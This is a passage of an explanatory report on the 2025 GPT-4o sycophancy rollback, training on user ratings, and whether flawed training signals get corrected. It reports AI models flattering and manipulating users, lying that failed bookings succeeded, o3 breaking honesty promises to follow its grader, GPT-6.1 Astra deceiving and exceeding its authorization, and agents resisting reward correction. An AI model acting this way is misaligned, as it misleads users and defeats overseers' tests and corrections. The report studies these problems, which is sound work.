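The effect was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts rarely appeared in its answers until malicious votes made up half of a set of 10,000 examples, and even then only 16% of answers contained them. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, appearing in 60% of answers with far fewer malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing tendencies is easier than overwriting facts it has learned. Models also already tend to flatter and encourage, though the researchers did not test those behaviors.

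They did not train a commercial system on malicious votes, and a company could limit how much any one account contributes or look for suspicious voting patterns. But filtering can introduce unexpected biases, which is partly why Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in their heart data.

### Targeted manipulation of real users

Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companies known to train on user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. In another, a Replika chatbot encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The researchers say the Chai conversations look consistent with what their own chatbot learned, and that training for engagement could have been the cause.

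This evidence is suggestive at most. Companion apps attract lonely people, so distressing cases might occur on them regardless of how the companies trained their models. Nobody has shown what those chatbots would have said without such training, or whether they treated other users differently. Williams and colleagues also mention a third prominent case, on a platform that has not disclosed whether it trains on user feedback.

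To demonstrate targeting, a company would need to compare versions trained with and without users' ratings and show that only the version trained with them gives worse advice to the people likely to reward it. Meta's experiment had both versions but did not make that comparison. The 2024 study of evaluators showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, but the model had no users to single out. For flattery, the live experiments show a warmer tone and unnecessary farewells, but not the extravagant praise that people got from GPT-4o. The simulations make it plausible that a model could learn targeted manipulation from real users' ratings, but no published experiment with people has confirmed this or ruled it out.

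## Did the rollback and later changes fix the problem?

The rollback removed the most flattering version of GPT-4o, but not the sycophancy people had noticed before that version's release. GPT-4o stayed ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The new model flattered users much less, according to OpenAI and outside researchers. But OpenAI kept using user feedback in training, and by December its chief executive was telling staff to make better use of it.

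### What the rollback left in place

The restored version, GG, was one of the updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with that model, says that editing a system prompt has less effect than changing post-training.

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) may explain why going back one version was not enough. It reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices since before its release in May 2024. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices as a training signal. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

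Early versions trained heavily on this signal were hardly better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, the voting website also known as Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. Engineers kept relying on the signal in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

If this account is right, the April update added the thumbs reward to a model that user feedback had already shaped, and the rollback removed that reward but left the effects of the earlier feedback. That would fit the strange emails of March and Meta's finding that Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more than annotators did. But the article does not give the weight of the older signal, and nobody has published a version of GPT-4o trained without it.

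### Crises during ChatGPT conversations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

These cases can't be attributed to the withdrawn update, because HH was in general use for five days at most and the reporters describe people returning for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. Some cases began before the update. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could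 "degrade" in long conversations, which is a different fault from rewarding the model for thumbs-ups.

It is also hard to say how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The reporters collected cases, so their count has no comparison group. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI made this estimate after releasing GPT-5, and many of those people would presumably have been ill anyway. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more.

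In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. If it had been, it could have compared how often they appeared before and after each update.

### How OpenAI measured GPT-5

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and it published results from such tests with GPT-5 on 7 August. It had also changed GPT-5's training by grading the model's responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward signal. This resembles the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues later proposed, although OpenAI's grade presumably covered flattery as well as agreement with false beliefs.

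The system card compares GPT-4o with the fast version of GPT-5, which answers most questions, and with the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast | GPT-5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Real use, free users | baseline | −69% | not given |
| Real use, paying users | baseline | −75% | not given |

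OpenAI measured the scores in the top row using a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could provoke a bad response. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from PCWPlus, gives the usual summary, that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Because OpenAI picked messages likely to provoke bad responses, neither percentage is the rate of sycophantic replies in everyday use.

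The other two rows come from early A/B tests, in which OpenAI graded a random sample of responses to real users. These tests are better evidence of what people experienced, but OpenAI published only the relative change. If 4% of GPT-4o's responses had been sycophantic, the rate would have fallen to about 1.2% for free users and 1% for paying users. If the starting rate had been 20%, it would still have been about 6% for free users after the change.

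The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o rather than HH, so the improvement over HH was probably larger than these figures. They also don't show whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o had been in 2024, before the updates that people complained about.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to report its results. If similar graders produced both sets of scores, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever the graders recognized as sycophantic. The system card's sycophancy section doesn't define the term or give examples of responses that counted, so readers can't judge how much a grader might miss. Adler's worry about models that avoid sycophancy only when people would notice also applies here.

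OpenAI also worked on a fault much like the invented bookings in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. It gave the thinking version tasks with disabled tools or error messages and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, the new model deceived the user 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. But lying about tools later rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which shows that such gains can be lost.

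### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers use their own graders, so their tests avoid the overlap between training and testing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat window that the public uses. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user in 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis or pseudoscience. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Research assistants pasted in the messages and graded every response for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

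GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Overt praise fell by less, about 53%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the average intensities from this study as 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. That drop is smaller than the ones OpenAI reported, but the study used unusually difficult scenarios and different grading.

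GPT-5 improved mainly by doing less harm. The good behaviours became only slightly more common, and it still rarely challenged the user. Someone who believed the government controlled the weather would have heard less praise for the theory, but often no objection. The study was small, with one conversation per scenario for each version, and the human graders agreed only moderately with each other.

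Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o when they compared the two in October. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had updated the default model that month with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. These findings are relevant to sycophancy because a sycophantic chatbot may validate a user's delusions, but a chatbot that handles a crisis well can still praise a bad business plan.

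### Newer models

In November 2026, Klem and Peters published a larger comparison of four newer systems: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected 57,000 responses to quarrels from the Reddit forum used in the ELEPHANT test. They sent the same prompts through each company's consumer website and through its API, which lets developers' programs use a model directly.

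A grading model checked responses to 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, recording whether each response validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. The researchers also told 1,000 quarrels from both sides and counted it as moral sycophancy when a model found neither writer at fault. This second measure does not depend on the grading model or Reddit's verdicts, because a model that clears both sides contradicts itself.

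Sycophancy was generally more common on the consumer websites than through the APIs. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, so a behaviour found in half of API responses would appear in about 88% of website responses. DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both sides of blame in 43% of quarrels on its website and 82.3% through its API.

Klem and Peters suggest that one reason for the difference is the instructions companies add to their consumer products, often to make them warmer. They could not test this because outsiders can't switch those instructions off. In a recent review, 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies had mainly used APIs, so they may have underestimated how much flattery the public gets. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API than on the website, so there is no simple correction.

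Klem and Peters tested each system at one point in time, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT has improved since GPT-5. A Stanford study, described in a Russian news article by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), looked at change over time. The researchers took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and tried the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after someone first described them. Three faults had grown stronger, including agreeing with the user.

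This is consistent with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because sycophancy can fall in one company's products even if the trend across 20 models doesn't show it. But it is evidence against the idea that sycophancy will fade as models become more capable, as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" did.

When TechRadar published *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* in September 2026, Reddit users were divided over whether ChatGPT still flattered people. Users said newer versions felt less agreeable than GPT-4o, but the reporter wondered whether the flattery had only become harder to spot.

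### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, but many users found GPT-5 cold. One wrote on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that people without delusions can also form powerful bonds with a model. It argues that companies should give users several months' notice before withdrawing one, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That seems reasonable for an ordinary product, but it is more difficult when the quality users will miss is the one the company is trying to remove.

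The protests also raise a problem for OpenAI's first promise after the rollback, which was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some of these people had talked to GPT-4o for months and still preferred it after trying the replacement, so a survey of long-term satisfaction might well have favoured the more flattering model. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight helps if people tire of flattery, as Goldman did, but not if they grow attached to it.

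OpenAI tried to satisfy both groups by letting users choose a personality. It said all the new personalities "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy" (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a minimum standard by August 2025, which it had lacked in April, but Dataconomy does not report how strict it was.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told OpenAI employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned of the message from four employees, report that he said the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange that spring over sycophancy, according to Schechner and colleagues.

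In early December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He also said OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now enjoy the benefits. These included an increase in daily users, which one person who had worked on GPT-4o described as "a 'wow' bump".

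Altman also wanted more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user. This could make it more agreeable. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of people's conversations with a model in their daily lives. Context from those conversations made four of the five models the researchers tested more agreeable, and a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect.

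None of this shows that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering to meet its targets. People may also use a chatbot more because it is faster or more reliable. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But OpenAI remained under pressure to meet its targets, and ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

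### OpenAI's other promises

Besides the sycophancy tests, OpenAI promised in its two posts about the rollback to let bad behaviour block a launch, try some models on volunteers first, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and tell users more about updates.

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only an impression. The company has since given up a release over behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

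By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as a major expected improvement at working without human help. By then, the company had also introduced an alignment test that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview for that model.

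Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of its authorization and the other whether it reported its actions properly, so the fault was not sycophancy. HH, by contrast, had done well on its formal tests, and it is still unknown whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular model because a few experts were uneasy.

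The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is a less encouraging example. Schechner and colleagues report that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. This shows that executives could still reject requests for delay because of competition. It did not break the promise, because Schechner and colleagues do not report that those employees objected to the model's behaviour.

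**Trials with volunteers.** OpenAI said it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", to hear from interested users before a launch. "In some cases" is so vague that it is almost impossible to check whether OpenAI kept this promise. Volunteers might also fail to catch flattery, since the users in the April A/B tests had liked HH.

OpenAI has not published a measure of long-term satisfaction or the weight it gives to one. Its spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Returning is a longer-term signal than a click, but HH, the version OpenAI rolled back, had also done well on return visits.

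**Telling users about updates.** In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. The sycophancy results for GPT-5 are far more informative than the release notes for HH. Outsiders still have trouble telling when a model has changed. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the address programs use to reach a model) two months apart and found its behaviour had completely reversed.

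OpenAI had also promised better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. In October 2026, it reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty, care and faithfulness to what people intend, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. The change may help with flattery that no rule describes. But the Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released HH, the GPT-4o update it later rolled back, so the tests and rewards probably matter more than the Spec's wording.

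### Does OpenAI still train on thumbs?

OpenAI has not said whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a separate reward. In December 2025, it told the Journal that it had adjusted post-training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. That suggests OpenAI gave the feedback less weight or strengthened other signals to offset it, rather than removing it. Altman's request for better use of user signals came after this adjustment.

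User preferences also helped train GPT-5's router, the component that chooses whether the fast or the thinking version answers a question. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it continuously trained the router on real signals, including how often users preferred a response, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. The router could learn to send people to whichever version they find more pleasant, though it can't learn to flatter them itself because it doesn't write the answers.

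Whether OpenAI removed the thumbs reward or only offset it with a penalty matters when the grader fails to recognize a response as sycophantic. In the earlier worked example, a thumbs reward of 1.5 for agreeing raised agreement to 40%, and a penalty of 0.5 brought it back to 20%. Lowering the thumbs reward to 1 would have had the same effect. But if the grader misses a sycophantic response, the penalty doesn't apply and the full reward of 1.5 remains, whereas a thumbs reward lowered to 1 stays at 1. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published scores which remedy it relied on, because the scores count only the sycophancy that its graders detect.

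## Does the episode show that a flawed training signal gets corrected in time?

OpenAI's rollback shows that a company can quickly correct a flawed training signal when the result is obvious to the public. It is much weaker evidence that a company can do so when the flaw affects few people, or when the affected people enjoy it. In April 2025, users' ratings favoured the flattering model in both training and the A/B tests, and the correction depended on people complaining elsewhere.

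The episode is relevant to an older dispute about AI. Some people argue from Goodhart's law that strongly optimizing any proxy ends badly. Others reply that, in practice, developers revise proxies whenever they go wrong, so the gap between proxy and goal stays small.

### Why a fixed proxy can end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the pessimistic claim. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so eventually the AI can improve the ones in its objective only by making the others worse.

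Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. None of them can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement quality. The starting values in this table are invented.

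| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps the designer at first, but past some point it does harm, even though the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this reversal is likely across a wide range of environments and rewards.

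Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided the neglected features can fall far enough. But the theorem assumes that improving one thing eventually requires making another worse. Real goals often improve together, as when a more accurate answer both pleases users and helps them.

Some proxies remain useful under optimization, despite Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes cases where the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, and "strong" cases where optimization drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes the difference to the size of the proxy's largest errors. If the proxy sometimes overrates a response enormously, while excellent responses are only somewhat better than average, the highest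 scores will mostly go to overrated responses.

The pessimistic case is stronger for very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of AIs exploiting a flawed objective are harmless and that developers can usually fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want.

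In their model, the danger comes from competence. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score for its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly.

### The case for continual correction

Both proofs concern a fixed objective, but companies change theirs all the time. OpenAI defended this way of working in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, about seven weeks before the GPT-4o update. The company now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, where it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in one leap. It would learn from each system how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most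 of the post but accused the company of rewriting its own history in it.

OpenAI did not promise that this would always work. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and wrote that it might have to confine future models to controlled settings if the risks became unacceptable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the optimists some theoretical support. In a second version of their model, the designer checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then keep the proxy, change it or switch the AI off. Every step is an improvement if the proxy always covers whatever matters most at the time, and the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. In the example above, the designer would stop at the middle stage, where all four features matter equally and no proxy made from two of them would help.

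*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated correction in simulations. The researchers retrained the reward model several times and measured how much training raised the scores it gave without improving the responses. This problem shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. A "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgment, and its standards did not change in response to the model being trained, whereas a real user's might.

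Optimists can also accept an imperfect fix. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that small differences between an AI's goals and people's may not be catastrophic.

### What the rollback supports

The April episode fits the optimistic account in several ways. OpenAI recognized the fault about two days after the update reached everyone and had reversed the update by the fourth day. It then added tests for sycophancy, and its next default model flattered users less.

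OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its post of 2 May, writing that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and that its tests would sometimes lag behind. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, even if a fault was too small for an emergency rollback, OpenAI could soon have fixed it in another round of training.

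The post also gives a reason why no company could choose one signal that would always be right. OpenAI had seen more people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Thumbs ratings might work tolerably well when people mostly want help with code, but much less well when they ask whether to leave a spouse. A company can only discover that people's requests have changed by watching how they use the product.

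### What caught the fault

The ratings before the release showed no sign of the fault. Testers warned about it, and the public complained once the update was out.

The other channels arguably worked before the release, and OpenAI only needed to take them more seriously, since it had the information and released the update anyway. But a company that corrects a model in response to complaints tends to stop when the complaints die down. OpenAI went back to a version that it also considered too flattering and kept it as the default until August.

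John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a more general objection. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop their programs from reporting others. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off and the executive can no longer see what to fix. Wentworth argues that training on human feedback hides problems in the same way, because it rewards a model whenever people overlook one.

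Wentworth's claim that training on approval "actively breaks" the process of correction has experimental support but is too sweeping. In the study by Wen and colleagues, such training made wrong answers harder for people to spot, and in the simulations, the booking chatbot learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded. In April, though, training on approval made the fault easier to see, because the flattery became so extravagant that it was obvious in screenshots.

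Wentworth quotes a more moderate version of the argument from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano expects people to keep improving their proxies successfully "for a while". He argues that as systems become more complex, people will no longer understand them well enough to judge the repairs and will have to rely on other easily measured proxies. He and OpenAI could therefore agree about the April 2025 episode but disagree about later systems.

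### When feedback changes the people who give it

To revise its training signal, a company needs feedback that reflects what people want. But a chatbot talks to the people whose feedback it will learn from, and those conversations can change what they want.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an AI's interference with the process that trains or updates its reward. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid and should collect diamonds, but its reward mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the reward if the agent walks past. The agent can also walk onto squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

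An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both rewards to positive and collects everything. An agent that plans to protect its current reward walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. In both cases the user is ready to correct the mistake, but the agent's objective gives it a reason to prevent the correction.

Everitt and colleagues show that some designs remove the incentive. One agent judges its plans by its current reward and ignores possible changes to it. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. Another agent uses the reward that people would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, safe course of action. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be to collect ratings from people who had not been using the new version.

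These results apply to agents that plan ahead and act in the same world where people set their rewards. Nothing published suggests that GPT-4o planned to change its users.

However, a chatbot can influence people without planning to. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people more certain they were right, and people rated those replies higher. If training makes such replies more common, the users who give the next round of ratings may have become less willing to hear criticism.

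*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, his total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Training that maximises his total rating over three or more steps will therefore favour converting him.

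If the company then notices a problem and collects new ratings, the new ratings will still favor the old policy, because Bob now asks for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in" and warn that retraining the reward model from time to time may not undo it.

Training that optimizes only one step ahead would spare Bob, but it would not prevent every kind of harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later, so training accounts for that loss only if it optimizes further ahead. Flattery could resemble clickbait if the user tires of it, or Bob's case if the user grows attached to it.

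Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as those they have at the start, at each moment or at the end. Every rule either permits some harmful influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. The difficulty is partly philosophical, because people change their minds for good reasons too. Teachers and therapists, for example, influence what people want, and many of those people are later glad of it.

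The people who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 may have become dependent on its flattery, or they may have learned what they liked in a chatbot. Their ratings would look the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues' toy examples use numbers chosen to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how much months of flattery would change real users' ratings.

### Four conditions for correction

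Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a person who can see what is happening, react in time and change the objective without interference. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot look at everything, so it also depends on enough people reporting a fault. For a flawed training signal, this suggests four conditions:

- Someone who would object to the fault can see it.
- The fault is widespread enough to stand out.
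- The company can reverse it before it does lasting damage.
- Reports arrive through a channel that the training does not reward.

The last condition rules out thumbs ratings if the company has trained the model on them. The table applies the conditions to the April update and to the simulation by Williams and colleagues in which 2% of users rewarded harmful replies.

| Condition | April update | Targeted simulation |
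|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, especially in screenshots | Only in conversations with the targeted users |
| Widespread | Yes | No |
| Reversible | Yes for the model, not always for its effects | Yes for the model, not always for its effects |
| Separate channel | Yes, testers and public posts | None |

Some invented numbers show how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose one in a million people who recognize a fault posts about it. If all 500 million weekly users recognize the fault, the expected number of posts is 500. If the fault affects only 2% of users, and one in a hundred of those recognizes it, then 100,000 people recognize it and the expected number of posts is 0.1.

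The April update was less reversible than its quick rollback suggests. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, but it could not undo a decision that someone had made on the new model's advice, such as stopping their medication. A rollback also would not undo a relapse that a targeted chatbot had encouraged in a recovering addict.

The simulation fails the fourth condition partly because it was designed with ratings as the only feedback. Real users have relatives, doctors and lawyers who may notice that something is wrong. A fault that harmed 2% of ChatGPT's users would affect so many people that some cases would probably become public.

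Harms that happen in private might become public slowly. Many of the mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries documented came to light through families, lawsuits and journalists, often months after the conversations. Nobody has shown that training on ratings caused those crises, but the delays give some idea of how long a company may wait to hear about such harm.

### Models that side with their grader

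OpenAI's main fix after the rollback was to test for sycophancy. A test is only useful if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning can make this less likely. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied whether models follow the grader (the automated process that scores their work) when it rewards something different from what users or developers want.

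It is hard to observe whether a model is following the grader, because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Stating a conflict between the grader and the user in the prompt doesn't work well as a way to find out. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and sided with the user.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to do what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership. The researchers first tested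 the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

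| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, the side the models favored changed comparatively little.

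When persuaded that honesty was rewarded, the late version broke the promise 9% of the time. Without any of the documents, it did so nearly as often as in the 87% condition. This large improvement is some reason for optimism, because it suggests that correcting a reward can work well where the model expects the reward to apply.

OpenAI both trained and tested GPT-5 on sycophancy scores, which makes it hard to know how the model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues add that more training may not solve this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences scores as high as one that shares the developer's aims.

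The study does not show that GPT-4o did anything like this. A model can learn to flatter because flattery earned rewards in training, without representing a grader. The o3 versions learned from automated graders, not users' clicks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They suggest that a chatbot trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to rewards in conversation, but they have not tested this.

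### Faults that nobody reports

The April update is well known because its fault was easy to notice. Suppose a company's training introduces ten faults, and the public notices only one, which the company promptly fixes. The public will then know of one fault and one successful correction, however much harm the other nine are doing. More rollbacks like the one in April would show that companies can fix conspicuous faults, but would give little evidence of how many others remain.

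Optimists can answer that companies don't have to wait for complaints. OpenAI now replays real conversations with unreleased models, and Højmark and colleagues found a worrying trend in o3 that no user could have reported. A company could also keep some tests out of training, ask people months later how its advice had turned out, and compare its model's replies to users with different profiles. These checks would meet the fourth condition much more reliably than public complaints would.

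Tests provide an independent check on the training signal only while the company keeps them separate from training. Once it repeatedly chooses models by their score on a test, it is optimizing for another proxy, as OpenAI did with its A/B tests in April 2025.

Pessimists can also question whether small, quickly corrected faults predict what later faults will be like. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a form of Goodhart's law in which strong optimization takes a system outside the range of typical cases, where its behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning. Correcting the fault in four days was fast enough for a chatbot that flattered people, but might be far too slow for a system that could do irreversible damage in an afternoon. Marklund and colleagues conclude that a system with a fixed, outcome-based objective is safe only if developers limit its capabilities, and that the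 right limit would still leave it useful. Developers who rely on correction face a similar choice about limiting capabilities, because a more capable system leaves them less time to notice a mistake.
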